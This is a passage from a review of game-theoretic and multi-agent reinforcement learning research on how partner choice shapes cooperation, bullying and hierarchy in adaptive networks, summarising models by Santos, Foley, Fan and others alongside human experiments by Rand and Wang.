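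Inequality in degree peaked around the critical ratio, where a few surviving cooperators attracted many ties and became hubs. When ties changed slowly, cooperators died out and the best-connected agents had few extra ties. At higher ratios, more cooperators survived and shared the ties, so the network became less unequal again. Large hubs in this model are therefore a sign that cooperators were scarce at some point. The fastest partner change gives more cooperation with less hub concentration.

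### What remains after cooperation has won

In the active-linking model, inequality in the number of ties is temporary. Suppose there are about 100 agents, half of them cooperators, and that 90% of pairs of cooperators and 30% of all other pairs are linked. Cooperators then have about 60 ties each and defectors about 30, and the ratio of the variance in the number of ties to the mean is about 5. Once everyone cooperates, all agents have about 90 ties and the ratio drops to 0.1. Ties between cooperators also continue to break and form at random, so an agent with a few more ties than the others has them by chance and will soon lose its lead.

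In the model of Santos and colleagues, the network stays unequal because two cooperators never cut their tie. Once the last defector is gone, every agent is satisfied and nothing changes again. The hubs that formed while defectors remained stay in place, so the degrees Santos and colleagues measured at the end of each run include them. The hierarchy is stable in the first two senses, since it keeps the same shape and the same agents on top, but no agent acts to maintain it.

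They did not test what happens when a hub in such a network starts defecting. Its partners would be dissatisfied and could leave, whereas the cooperators around a defecting leader in Zimmermann and colleagues' model had to stay. At a high timescale ratio, many partners would probably leave before they copied the hub, so the damage should be smaller, as Eguíluz and colleagues suggested.

Cooperators can also become safe from defectors without converting them. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2018) studies a model in which a cooperator can drop a defector without its consent and link to someone else chosen at random. A run stops when no cooperator is linked to a defector. If both strategies survive until then, the network has split into two separate parts, one with only cooperators and one with only defectors.

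Reputation is the most plausible source of a lasting hierarchy in these models. In *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, Khoo, Fu and Pauls (2016) give each agent a score equal to the number of times it has cooperated. An agent that changes partners drops its lowest-scoring partner and, if it has the information, links to the highest-scoring agent it can find. Cooperators became hubs this way, and the inequality continued to develop in the long run. When agents could link only to others nearby, with at most 24 partners each, the hubs stayed small and cooperation eventually declined.

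The inequality can last because of the scoring rule. Agents still drop their lowest-scoring partners after everyone has started cooperating, so the highest scorers keep gaining ties. An agent that has cooperated from the beginning also stays ahead of later converts as long as it keeps cooperating, because everyone's score rises by the same amount. Early cooperators could therefore hold their positions even though later converts now behave equally well. In the model by Santos and colleagues, agents look only at a partner's current strategy, so a longer record of cooperation brings no advantage.

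### Do people behave like the models?

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested these ideas on people in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), nearly 800 volunteers took part in groups of 20 to 30. In some groups, players were given new neighbours at random; in others, the network stayed fixed, or players could change their ties either slowly or frequently. Cooperation stayed high when players could change their ties frequently and declined in the other three conditions. Players tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators, substantially changing the network's structure. Rand and colleagues concluded that the results confirmed the predictions of a set of evolutionary models.

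People can also sustain cooperation without changing partners. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested the rule for fixed networks, which weighs the value of help against the number of neighbours. They found that cooperation stayed high on networks that met this condition and declined on those that did not. Changing partners therefore matters most when people have many neighbours or help is worth little more than it costs.

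In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) let players choose whom to approach and whom to drop. In the 2011 experiment, the software had picked the pairs whose ties could change, and nobody could refuse a new tie. In the 2012 experiment, either partner could end a tie alone, but a new one needed the consent of both. Players saw up to five rounds of everyone's past choices. Each game had 24 players and lasted 12 rounds, and each player started with five partners. The opportunities to change ties ranged from one in the whole game to five after every round.

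When players could change ties after every round or every third round, between 80% and 100% of them cooperated for most of the game. Cooperation in fixed groups typically starts at 50–60% and falls to around 10%. But near the end of the game, cooperation among the players who could change ties collapsed and finished as low as in the fixed networks. The evolutionary models don't show this collapse because their agents don't know that a last round is coming.

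The results support the claim that partner change promotes cooperation, but they differ on whether it must reach a critical speed. Rand and colleagues found no clear effect in their slow condition, which suggested a threshold. Wang and colleagues found large gains from one change every three rounds, smaller additional gains at higher speeds, and no sign of a threshold. They attribute the difference from Rand and colleagues' result to the players' freedom to choose their partners. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, an experiment with 1,529 people in 90 networks, cooperation was highest at intermediate speeds.

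Wang and colleagues compared the most speeds within one design, but ran only about four games for each combination of speed and starting network. Their 108 participants played an average of about 21 games each, and this experience might have changed how they played, although the analysis corrected for it. The results of the three experiments differ too much to justify applying the critical ratio of 4 to people, let alone to AI agents that choose partners differently.

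#### How players avoided defectors

In the first version of Wang and colleagues' game, cooperators rarely cut their ties to defectors, although the models assume that they do. Only 10% of all changes to ties were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the proposals they got from defectors. The sorting that occurred came mostly from cooperators avoiding new ties with defectors, and from defectors seldom approaching cooperators.

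The payoffs explain much of this. A new tie to a cooperator was worth 4 points to a cooperator, while dropping a defector saved only 1, so players used their limited changes to add ties. Wang and colleagues then made contact with defectors more expensive:

| | First version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Defecting against a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Cooperating against a defector | −1 | −5 |
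| Both defect | 1 | −1 |
| Deletions among changes to ties | 10% | 22% |

Cooperation rose, even though the modified game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma and the greater loss from being exploited could have discouraged people from cooperating. In seven of the nine games in which players could change partners, more than 90% of players cooperated in at least nine of the 12 rounds. Letting players change all 23 possible ties every round worked no better than letting them change five.

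This result shows that the rewiring models rely on an assumption. When Santos and colleagues' agents drop a partner, they always get another, so the total number of ties stays the same and a bad tie takes up a place that a good one could have. In Wang and colleagues' game, players could add partners without dropping any, so they kept bad ties until these began to lower their payoffs. Whether cooperating AI agents cut off defectors may similarly depend on whether they can have only a limited number of partners.

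#### What happened to the hubs

The experiments give little support to the idea that hubs sustain cooperation. People in changing networks tend to give cooperators more partners than defectors, as the models predict. But in the first version of Wang and colleagues' experiment, when players could make three or five changes after every round, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by round four, with close to 23 partners each. Links were then hardly concentrated in hubs, yet most players were still cooperating.

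Cooperation held for several more rounds in the fully linked network, which is also a problem for the active-linking explanation. If every pair is always linked, the effective game is the original Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation should start to decline immediately. Wang and colleagues also found that cooperation started out higher than in fixed networks, before changing ties could have much affected anyone's earnings. Players seem to have cooperated partly because of what others might do later, which agents that only copy past success can't take into account.

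Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that when players could change partners, selfish behaviour spread from person to person but cooperation did not, which is another difference from imitation. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people in such networks cooperate to attract new partners, so it can make sense to start cooperating even when surrounded by defectors. An agent that copies its most successful neighbour would start cooperating only if it already had a cooperator nearby.

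## Partner choice among agents of unequal power

In the models so far, all agents earn the same payoffs for the same moves. In practice, some agents may have more money or computing power than others and win any open conflict, which leaves them little reason to give way. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulates agents of unequal power. When agents met at random, the strongest exploited the rest. When agents could choose whom to visit, they learned to avoid the strongest, who then earned less than the weakest.

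### The hawk-dove game and the host-guest convention

Foley and colleagues use the hawk-dove game. Two agents want the same resource, and each either insists on having it (hawk) or gives way (dove). In their main example, an agent earns the following:

| | Partner plays hawk | Partner plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays hawk | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays dove | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The best move here is the opposite of the partner's, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Playing hawk against a dove earns 1 rather than 0.6, and playing dove against a hawk earns 0.4 rather than 0. The snowdrift game has the same structure.

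If agents can't tell who will give way, each ends up playing hawk half the time. A quarter of encounters are then fights, and the average payoff is 0.5. Agents do better with a convention that settles who gives way. In each encounter, the agent who started it is the visitor and the other is the host. Under the ownership convention, hosts play hawk and visitors play dove. The host-guest convention reverses these roles. Both conventions prevent fights and raise the average payoff to 0.7, above the 0.6 agents would earn if everyone always played dove. Foley and colleagues define cooperation as following such a convention, even though it requires one agent in every encounter to be aggressive.

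The two conventions are equally efficient, and when agents meet at random, each emerges about half the time. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) found that partner choice strongly favours the host-guest convention in a version without differences in power. If a host happens to give way often, others learn to visit it and play hawk when they do, and a few such hosts become hubs. Eventually one hub visits another and learns that playing hawk works there too, so it now gives way at home and plays hawk when visiting. The rest of the population soon learns to do the same. Once all hosts give way, agents have no reason to prefer one host over another, and the hubs disappear.

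Animals that own a territory usually win contests over it. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, think the main reason is probably that owners are stronger or value the territory more. Smead and Forber (2020), in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, report that ownership norms rarely evolve when stakes are low but predominate when they are high. The host-guest convention is therefore most plausible where a host loses little by giving way.

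### How the agents learn

The agents in the imitation models copy richer neighbours. Those of Foley and colleagues take no notice of what others earn and learn only from their own payoffs, through a rule called Roth-Erev reinforcement. Each agent has a weight for every option: two for its moves as a host, two for its moves as a visitor, and one for each agent it could visit. Apart from occasional random errors, it chooses an option with a probability proportional to its weight. After an encounter, it updates the weights by

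$$w' = (1-\delta)\,w + \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the payoff for the option it chose and zero for the others. The discount $\delta$ is normally 0.01, so old experience fades by 1% per update.

Suppose an agent starts with all its weights at 1, plays hawk on its first visit and earns 1. Its visitor weights are now 1.99 for hawk and 0.99 for dove, which raises its probability of playing hawk on the next visit from 50% to 67%. The probability of visiting the same host again rises from 5% to 10%. Hosts don't update their partner weights, because they can't control who visits them.

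The standard simulation had 20 agents and ran for a million rounds, and Foley and colleagues averaged most results over 200 random seeds. The main results also held in populations of up to 500 agents. In every round, each agent makes one visit and can receive up to 19. Each agent's power is represented by its rank, from 1 to 20. When two hawks meet, the higher-ranked agent earns $f$ and the other earns nothing. Foley and colleagues varied $f$ from 0, where rank makes no difference, to 1, where the winner of a fight earns as much as it would from meeting a dove. Agents don't know anyone's rank at the start and have to learn from experience whom they can beat.

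### Random meeting produces two classes

The top-ranked agent wins every fight, so against a hawk it earns $f$ by fighting and 0.4 by giving way. Playing hawk already earns more against a dove, and once $f$ reaches 0.4 it earns at least as much against a hawk. The top agent then stops following the convention and plays hawk both at home and away. Foley and colleagues call such agents bullies. The threshold depends only on the payoff for giving way to a hawk, not on population size.

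Lower-ranked agents sometimes lose, so they need a larger $f$ for fighting to always be worthwhile. If $R$ is the probability that an agent outranks a randomly chosen opponent, the condition becomes $R \cdot f \geq 0.4$. With 20 agents, the top four meet this condition at $f = 0.5$, the top seven at $f = 0.6$ and the top ten at $f = 0.76$.

When bullies are few, the other agents keep to the convention. Even the weakest can play hawk when visiting, because most mid-ranked hosts have learned to give way to strong visitors. But when bullies make up about half the population, a weak visitor is too likely to meet one, and giving way becomes its best move whether it is visiting or hosting. In the simulations, the convention collapsed near $f = 0.7$, after which the top half of the ranking always played hawk and the bottom half always played dove.

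Random meeting also harms the whole population. Foley and colleagues report that 31% of interactions were fights, most of which probably occurred because agents who followed the host-guest convention kept meeting bullies. At $f = 0.6$, for example, seven of the 20 agents should be bullies. If everyone else follows the convention, all visitors play hawk and 35% of hosts fight back.

### Partner choice isolates the bullies

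When agents can choose whom to visit, the top agent still turns aggressive at $f = 0.4$, but the convention survives among most of the others even at $f = 1$. A visitor earns 0 when its host is a bully and 1 when its host gives way, so its weight for visiting the bully falls. Each agent learns to avoid the bully on its own. Foley and colleagues contrast this with the usual explanation of how human groups controlled bullies, in which weaker members form a coalition, which requires communication and coordination.

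Above the threshold, agents always follow the host-guest convention. All agents except the lowest-ranked can find someone weaker to visit, so they learn to play hawk when visiting. Hosts therefore mostly face aggressive visitors who outrank them, and do best by giving way.

Bullies peaked at about 20% of the population, at $f = 0.7$, and made up only about 15% at $f = 0.9$, so more power does not always produce more bullies. When winning a fight yields almost as much as meeting a dove, the top agent no longer prefers some partners over others. It therefore also visits other strong agents, who lose to it and have more reason to give way.

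In the Prisoner's Dilemma models of the previous section, cooperation survived only when agents changed partners quickly. Here the convention survived even when agents learned which partners to choose 100,000 times more slowly than they learned strategies. One likely reason is that giving way is already a weak agent's best response to a bully, so the convention persists while agents are still learning whom to avoid.

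The model limits the harm a bully can do because each agent makes only one visit per round. An isolated bully can still take from one host at a time, but avoidance would be less effective at containing an AI agent that could approach hundreds of others at once. Foley and colleagues also note that their bullies cannot change the rules of the game, for instance by stopping others from choosing partners.

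### Is there a hierarchy?

Foley and colleagues write in their abstract that with partner choice "the competitive hierarchy never forms", but in their results they describe a hierarchy that does form. Both statements can be right because they fit different senses of hierarchy.

At high values of $f$, agents visit all those ranked below them about equally often, so nearly all visits are to lower-ranked agents. Only the lowest-ranked agent must visit those above it. In most pairs, the stronger agent is therefore always the visitor and always plays hawk, while the weaker one plays dove. This fits the definition of a dominance relation in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2013), which requires one side to persistently play hawk and the other dove.

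Visits are only weakly concentrated on a few hubs, and low-ranked agents receive the most. If agents divide their visits equally among those below them, the lowest-ranked of 20 agents receives about 3.5 visitors per round, the top agent receives almost none, and the variance in the number of visitors is below 1. Foley and colleagues give a variance of 1.12 for a comparable random network and about 18 for a star. They saw the most hub-like networks at $f = 0.2$, where rank hardly matters, and even there concentration peaked after about 5,000 rounds and then declined as the convention spread.

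No agent has authority either. A bully can take the resource from a host it visits, but it cannot make anyone visit it or decide how others divide their resources. Its strength also doesn't make it rich. In the example, the lowest-ranked agent earns 0.4 from each of its 3.5 visitors and 1 from its own visit, or 2.4 per round, while the top agent earns only 1, from its own visit. The abstract is therefore right that the strong don't end up above the weak in wealth or influence, and the results are right that visits follow rank.

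Foley and colleagues assigned the agents' ranks at random and kept them fixed for the whole run. The agents' choices therefore affected neither which agents ranked highest nor how long they stayed there.

### When rank follows earnings

In the third model, agents are re-ranked every 1,000 rounds by their accumulated payoffs, so no agent stays on top permanently. An agent that gives way at home attracts visitors, and the payoffs from their visits raise its rank. Eventually it plays hawk at home by accident and learns that it now wins fights.

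Suppose $f = 0.6$ and the agent has four visitors per round. It earns 1.6 from them by giving way and 2.4 by fighting, so it learns to fight. The visitors now earn nothing and gradually go elsewhere, until the agent has only the income from its own visit. Its rank falls, it starts losing fights at home, and it learns to give way again. The visitors then return and the cycle repeats. The agent's behaviour as a visitor hardly changes, since almost everyone plays hawk when visiting.

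The cycles begin at the same threshold, $f = 0.4$, and get shorter as $f$ increases, because agents learn more quickly to fight when the reward for winning is larger. In an example run from Foley and colleagues, all 20 agents spent close to 5% of the time at each rank, but some swung between the extremes while others mostly moved around the middle. Only agents that reached the bottom attracted enough visitors to climb to the top.

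About 11% of interactions were fights, compared with very few when ranks were fixed and 31% when agents met at random. Most of the fights in the first group happened during transitions, when visitors had not yet learned that a formerly generous host had turned aggressive.

When agents could choose partners and ranks followed earnings, inequality over the whole run almost disappeared because the agents took turns being rich. With partner choice and fixed ranks, some inequality remained, but it favoured the weak. Inequality was highest under random meeting, where bullies earned more than everyone else. Letting ranks follow earnings made no difference there, since nobody could avoid the bullies and their earnings kept their ranks high.

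The cycle depends partly on giving way being profitable, which lets an agent get rich by being exploited often. Foley and colleagues tested this by subtracting a cost from each encounter when they calculated ranks. When the cost cancelled out the payoff for giving way, the cycles stopped and ranks changed erratically, although the convention still emerged. An AI agent could therefore rise through popularity if it earns a small margin on each request, but not if it loses money on each one.

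The agents are also short-sighted. A host's weights reflect what it earned in each encounter, so the later loss of visitors does not count against fighting. An agent that could foresee this loss might keep giving way at home to retain its visitors, which could make its position last longer.

### Why ranks can look permanent

A bully loses rank only as fast as its visitors learn to avoid it. Suppose a visitor loses whenever it visits a certain host but earns 1 everywhere else. With the normal discount of 1%, the share of its visits that go to this host halves about every 69 rounds. If the discount for partner weights is 100 times smaller, halving takes about 6,900 rounds. The bully keeps collecting income in the meantime, and its rank falls later. Hosts that have started giving way also take longer to attract visitors, so the bully's successors rise more slowly.

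At $f = 0.4$, some cycles outlasted the million rounds in 2.5% of simulations when the discount was ten times smaller, and in 25% when it was 100 times smaller. At $f = 0.7$ and the smallest discount, this happened in only 1% of simulations. Someone watching one of these long cycles could easily think the ranks were permanent, although the agents were slowly moving towards a change at the top. Foley and colleagues suggest this may be why the rich seem to keep getting richer in real societies, even though people can in principle choose whom they deal with.

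Looking at ties as well as ranks helps distinguish a slow cycle from a lasting hierarchy. If the top agent's visitors are gradually leaving, its position is probably temporary, even if its rank has not changed yet.

### Hierarchies based on lasting differences in ability

Learning alone doesn't cause leaders to lose their position. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, Leimar and Bshary (2022) also simulated reinforcement learners, in groups of eight. Agents met at random and learned about each opponent individually. Most pairs established dominance in their first contest, and stable hierarchies formed, with average correlations between rank and fighting ability ranging from 0.75 to 0.89. Fighting caused injuries in this model, and when Leimar and Bshary removed all costs of fighting, the agents never stopped fighting and no hierarchy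 formed. Injuries could weaken a dominant agent, but it couldn't lose partners, because other agents had no way to avoid it.

Ability is even more firmly fixed in the model by Mao and Tino, where agents inherit it and keep it for life. An offspring's ability is close to its stronger parent's, apart from occasional random mutations. An agent that runs low on energy forms a group of three with idle agents nearby if food is within reach, rather than choosing its partners freely. The group then draws one member at random as its speaker, with better odds for more able agents, and each listener adds to its record of ties to that speaker.

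In 20 runs of 30,000 steps for each setting, whether directed order formed depended mainly on the size of the mutations. Abilities started at around 100, and when mutations had a standard deviation of 0.1 or less, trophic incoherence stayed above 0.9, which means almost no directed order. At about 0.5, only some runs became ordered. At 1 and 2, the runs consistently settled at low incoherence. Larger initial differences in ability mostly affected how quickly order formed.

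The rule for drawing speakers helps explain why the size of mutations matters. An agent's odds of becoming the speaker depend on the absolute difference in ability, and Mao and Tino can adjust the strength of this effect. If a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, an agent with an ability of 101 becomes the speaker in 58% of groups with two agents at 100. An agent at 100.1 does so in only 36%, close to the 33% expected by chance. With small mutations, agents therefore switch between speaking and listening almost at random, while large mutations keep producing agents that others repeatedly follow.

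The speakers gain little food from this order. An agent with an ability of 102 gets about 34% of the food in a group with two agents at 100, which is almost an equal share. Mao and Tino call the hierarchy stable in the sense that different runs reach similar levels of incoherence, not that the same agents remain on top. But unlike a bully in the model by Foley and colleagues, an agent in their model cannot lose its advantage by treating others badly, because its ability never changes and its listeners cannot avoid it.

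## Reinforcement learners that choose their partners

Most agents in the models described so far copied others or followed a fixed rule about whom to leave. Reinforcement learners have to learn from their own rewards whether to cooperate and which partners to keep. In several experiments they learned both and ended up cooperating. Hubs appeared in some of these experiments, but few researchers checked whether the hubs lasted.

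A reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of how much each action will earn it in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. Afterwards, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it actually earned:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[G - Q(s,a)]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$, $G$ is what the agent earned from that point on, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the estimate is 10, the agent earns 30 and the learning rate is 0.05, the new estimate is 11.

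Most of the learners in this section consider future as well as immediate payoffs, unlike the short-sighted agents in Foley and colleagues' hawk-dove model, so they can learn that they lose partners by cheating.

### Learning whom to choose

Much of the later work builds on *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019). In every round, each of 20 agents chose a partner, which could not refuse, and played one game of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it. Agents could see every agent's latest move, no matter which opponent it had been against. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing.

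When the software matched agents at random, they learned to defect and never stopped. When agents could choose their partners, they also began by defecting, because they did not yet know whom to pick. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, mainly to exploit them. From about 5,000 episodes, they learned to defect against partners who had defected, and exploitation became less profitable. After 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that repeats the partner's last move.

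An agent that defected to punish a cheat looked like a cheat itself in the next round, so others chose it less often. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most, although they depended on the Tit-for-Tat players to keep defectors in check.

A hierarchy formed early and then faded. While few agents cooperated, almost all agents chose the same few partners, and one or two stood at the centre of the network. These central agents gained little from being chosen, because most of the agents that chose them exploited them. As Tit-for-Tat spread, more agents became acceptable partners and ties were spread more evenly. Large hubs were a sign that cooperators were scarce, as in the simulation by Santos and colleagues.

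### Does ostracism cause cooperation?

Agents in these experiments learn to avoid defectors at about the same time as they learn to cooperate, which makes it hard to tell whether one causes the other. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two with a pair of learners. The two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever both want a tie, and otherwise earn nothing. By ostracism, the researchers mean connecting to cooperators and disconnecting from defectors. They fixed part of one agent's behaviour, let the agents learn the rest, and repeated each condition 15 times:

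| Fixed behaviour of one agent | Tie always in place | Tie up for decision at every step |
|---|---|---|
| None | No cooperation | No cooperation |
| Ostracises defectors | No cooperation | No cooperation |
| Always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation dips, then recovers |
| Plays Tit-for-Tat | Cooperation in most runs | Cooperation, sooner and without collapse |

In the third condition, the agent that always cooperated learned on its own to ostracize defectors. It sought a tie 63% of the time after its partner cooperated and 40% after its partner defected. When the researchers switched off learning about ties, so that both agents connected at random, cooperation almost disappeared. Ueshima and colleagues conclude that ostracism arises from cooperation and then reinforces it.

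The payoffs help explain why ostracism failed on its own. Two defectors earn nothing from each other, the same as if they had no tie. Losing a partner therefore hurts a defector only if that partner would have cooperated, so being ostracised by another defector does not hurt it.

This seems to conflict with *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), which summarises recent work as showing that learned partner selection is enough for cooperation to emerge. But the work it summarises mostly concerns larger populations, where a rare cooperator can look for another cooperator. An agent that leaves a pair has no other partner available.

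Even in a population, learning to leave defectors may not be enough for cooperation to win. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024) used the model of Santos and colleagues, with 1,000 agents, but let the agents learn when to cut a tie. The agents still copied their strategies in the game from more successful neighbours. More than 90% of them soon learned Out-for-Tat, which means leaving a partner who defected and staying with one who cooperated. This happened at every timescale ratio shown, including those where defection later won.

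When defection won, some agents then gave up Out-for-Tat and stayed with every partner. There is little point in leaving a defector if the replacement will probably defect too. Cooperation took over only when ties also changed fast enough relative to strategies. Leung and colleagues conclude that neither the partner rule nor the rise in cooperation alone causes the other.

They also imposed Out-for-Tat from the start to measure how much having to learn it hindered cooperation. Cooperation then needed less frequent rewiring, and the advantage grew with the number of ties per agent. At very high timescale ratios, however, the imposed rule left pairs of defectors connected only to each other. The model did not allow an agent to cut its last tie, so these defectors had no one else to copy, and cooperation fell.

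### Learners in the active-linking model

Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025), in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, removed imitation altogether. They started from the active-linking model of Pacheco and colleagues, in which cooperation depends on how long different ties last, and replaced both the imitation rule and the fixed linking rates with learning. Their 100 agents all have ties to each other at the start, and the results are averages over 200 simulations. Each agent learns three separate decisions:

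| Decision | What the agent knows | Whose consent it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Form a tie with a stranger | Its own last move | Both agents |
| Cut an existing tie | The partner's last move | Either agent |
| Cooperate or defect | The partner's last move | – |

Agents receive rewards only from playing. Each gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets −1. An episode contains 1,500 games, or about 30 per agent, and all agents update their estimates when it ends.

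With as many tie decisions as games, the population went through four phases:

1. **Episodes 0 to 500.** Agents learn to defect. Many also learn to accept ties with strangers, who are potential victims.
2. **Episodes 500 to 7,000.** More and more agents learn Out-for-Tat, and the number that always defect drops to about half the population.
3. **Episodes 7,000 to 10,000.** Out-for-Tat dominates, and the number of Tit-for-Tat players rises sharply.
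4. **From episode 10,000.** Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation replace defection. More than 80% of agents cooperate by episode 20,000, and eventually all do.

Fan and colleagues think that agents learn Out-for-Tat before Tit-for-Tat because it is easier to learn. Losses stop soon after an agent leaves a defector, whereas Tit-for-Tat benefits an agent only through its effect on later games. Out-for-Tat protects agents from exploitation while they discover the benefit of Tit-for-Tat.

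Once Tit-for-Tat is common, defecting no longer increases an agent's total reward. Tit-for-Tat copies a partner's last move, even if that move was against someone else, so an agent that defects against one partner can expect the next to defect against it. If all its partners play Tit-for-Tat, an agent that defects once and then cooperates gets 5 in the first game and −1 in the second, for a total of 4, compared with 6 for cooperating twice. Some agents can cooperate unconditionally without changing this, but if they made up more than half of the population, defecting every other game would again bring more reward than always cooperating, at least for an agent that did not lose ties by defecting.

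### Why very slow partner change also helped

The timescale ratio had a V-shaped effect on cooperation:

| Tie decisions per game | Agents cooperating at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone stays linked) | Below 20% |
| 0.001 | About 95% |
| 0.01 to 0.06 | About 40% |
| 0.1 or 0.2 and above | 100% |

The paper gives two ratios at which full cooperation starts, 0.1 in the text and 0.2 in a caption. 0.2 is more likely to be right, because a later passage lists 0.1 among the ratios without full cooperation.

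Neither figure is comparable with the critical ratio of 4 in the simulation by Santos and colleagues, because theirs is the ratio of tie changes to strategy changes, while this one is the ratio of tie decisions to games. Agents here update their strategies only once per episode. At a ratio of 0.1, each agent faces about three tie decisions between updates, and at 0.01 it faces about one every three updates. Full cooperation therefore begins roughly where agents can reconsider ties more often than strategies, which agrees with the active-linking model.

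The high cooperation at a ratio of 0.001 does not fit that model. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the network having far fewer ties than at higher ratios, and cite earlier work in which sparse networks favoured cooperation. The consent rules already favour a sparse network, because one agent can cut a tie but both must agree to form one. If all agents decided by tossing a coin, they would cut 75% of the ties that came up for a decision and form only 25% of the missing ones, and a quarter of all pairs would end up linked. At a ratio of 0.001, agents generally also learned to cut ties. Cooperators and defectors then had little contact, and the defectors eventually changed their strategy.

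Experiments on fixed networks partly support this explanation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 learners that played randomly chosen neighbours and could not change their ties. On random networks where each pair had more than a 20% chance of a tie, or about six ties per agent, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser networks did better, as did networks with longer paths between agents.

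But the number of ties can't be the whole explanation. Son and colleagues also used networks with an average of four ties per agent, and defection still increased when random shortcuts made the paths shorter. Even in the networks with long paths, up to 60% of games could end in mutual defection, far from the 95% cooperation in Fan and colleagues' slowest condition. Fan and colleagues did not directly test the effect of the number of ties by putting the same learners on a fixed network as sparse as the one they ended up with.

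If the V shape holds more widely, letting agents change partners somewhat more often could reduce cooperation. In Fan and colleagues' study, cooperation fell from 95% to 40% when tie decisions rose from 0.001 to 0.01 per game. However, they used a single learning rate and a single weight for future rewards, and they list other settings as the next thing to test. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which the learning rate and the weight for future rewards determine whether the learners end up with high cooperation, low cooperation or none.

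### Who has the most ties?

In the imitation models, successful cooperators became hubs, but among Fan and colleagues' learners, agents that always cooperated had fewer ties than the others for much of the run. This was because they had learned to drop defectors while most of the population was still defecting. At a ratio of 1, they caught up once the defectors had changed their strategy, and finished with about as many ties as the Tit-for-Tat players. At ratios of 0.01 and 0.1, they did not catch up.

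This suggests a flat network, but the data are averages for each strategy, so individuals could still differ widely. Fan and colleagues did not measure how unequally ties were distributed or whether the same agents kept the most, so they did not test for a lasting hierarchy.

The learned rules could leave agents with equal or unequal numbers of ties. If every agent cooperated, accepted all strangers and left only defectors, agents would gain ties without losing any until they all had the same number. In the simulations, the average number of ties levelled off after an early fall, so some agents were probably still refusing or cutting ties. An agent that learned early to refuse strangers might always have few ties, even though everyone now cooperates.

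### When every new partner is a stranger

Fan and colleagues' agents know the last move of anyone they play, even at a first meeting. In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), agents know nothing about a new partner. The 20 agents play in pairs, with the same payoffs as in the file-swapping example. After each game, either partner can leave, and the software then pairs both at random with other available agents. Agents can learn one way of acting for the first meeting with a partner and another for later ones.

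The agents learned to defect at the first meeting, stay with their partner, and cooperate afterwards. Russell and colleagues call the first stage a hazing period. From the second game on, most agents played Tit-for-Tat or always cooperated, and either stayed with their partners or used Out-for-Tat. Cooperation levelled off at about 75% after five million episodes of 20 rounds each. When agents were matched at random and could not choose to stay, they quickly learned to defect.

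Agents now lose points every time they change partners. At a first meeting both usually defect and earn 1 each, whereas established cooperators earn 3 each. One of them must then forgive the defection for cooperation to begin, because two Tit-for-Tat players would keep copying each other's defection. If one agent always cooperates from the second game on and its partner plays Tit-for-Tat, the forgiving agent earns 0 in the second game while its partner earns 5, and both cooperate from the third. Over the first two games, the forgiving agent earns 5 points less than it would have earned by staying with a cooperating partner.

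Cooperation stopped at 75% largely because agents had learned to defect when they first met a partner. About 25% of agents were still switching partners in each round. If they all ended up with someone new, roughly a quarter of games were first meetings.

The first-round defection alone would not deter a cheat. Suppose an agent always defects and gets a new partner every two rounds. If every partner forgives the first defection, the agent earns 1 and then 5, an average of 3. Two agents who defect once and then cooperate for the other 19 of 20 rounds average only 2.9. The cheat does worse in practice because cooperators stay together and are rarely available as new partners. If only half of its new partners forgive, its average drops to 2. In an example run from Russell and colleagues, the cooperators ended up paired together, and the defectors could exploit only other defectors.

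Some agents learned a harsher rule for first meetings, leaving partners that had cooperated and staying with those that had defected. They earned 5 points by defecting against a cooperator, then left before it could retaliate. A newcomer that starts by cooperating is therefore likely to lose both the points and the partner.

Letting agents choose a separate action for the third game onwards reduced cooperation. Mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes, because most agents now defected in the first two games. This longer hazing makes leaving a partner less attractive, but two agents who do change partners each lose at least 4 points instead of 2.

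Each agent in this model has one partner at a time, so hubs cannot form. The agents differ in how much they earn and how long their partnerships last.

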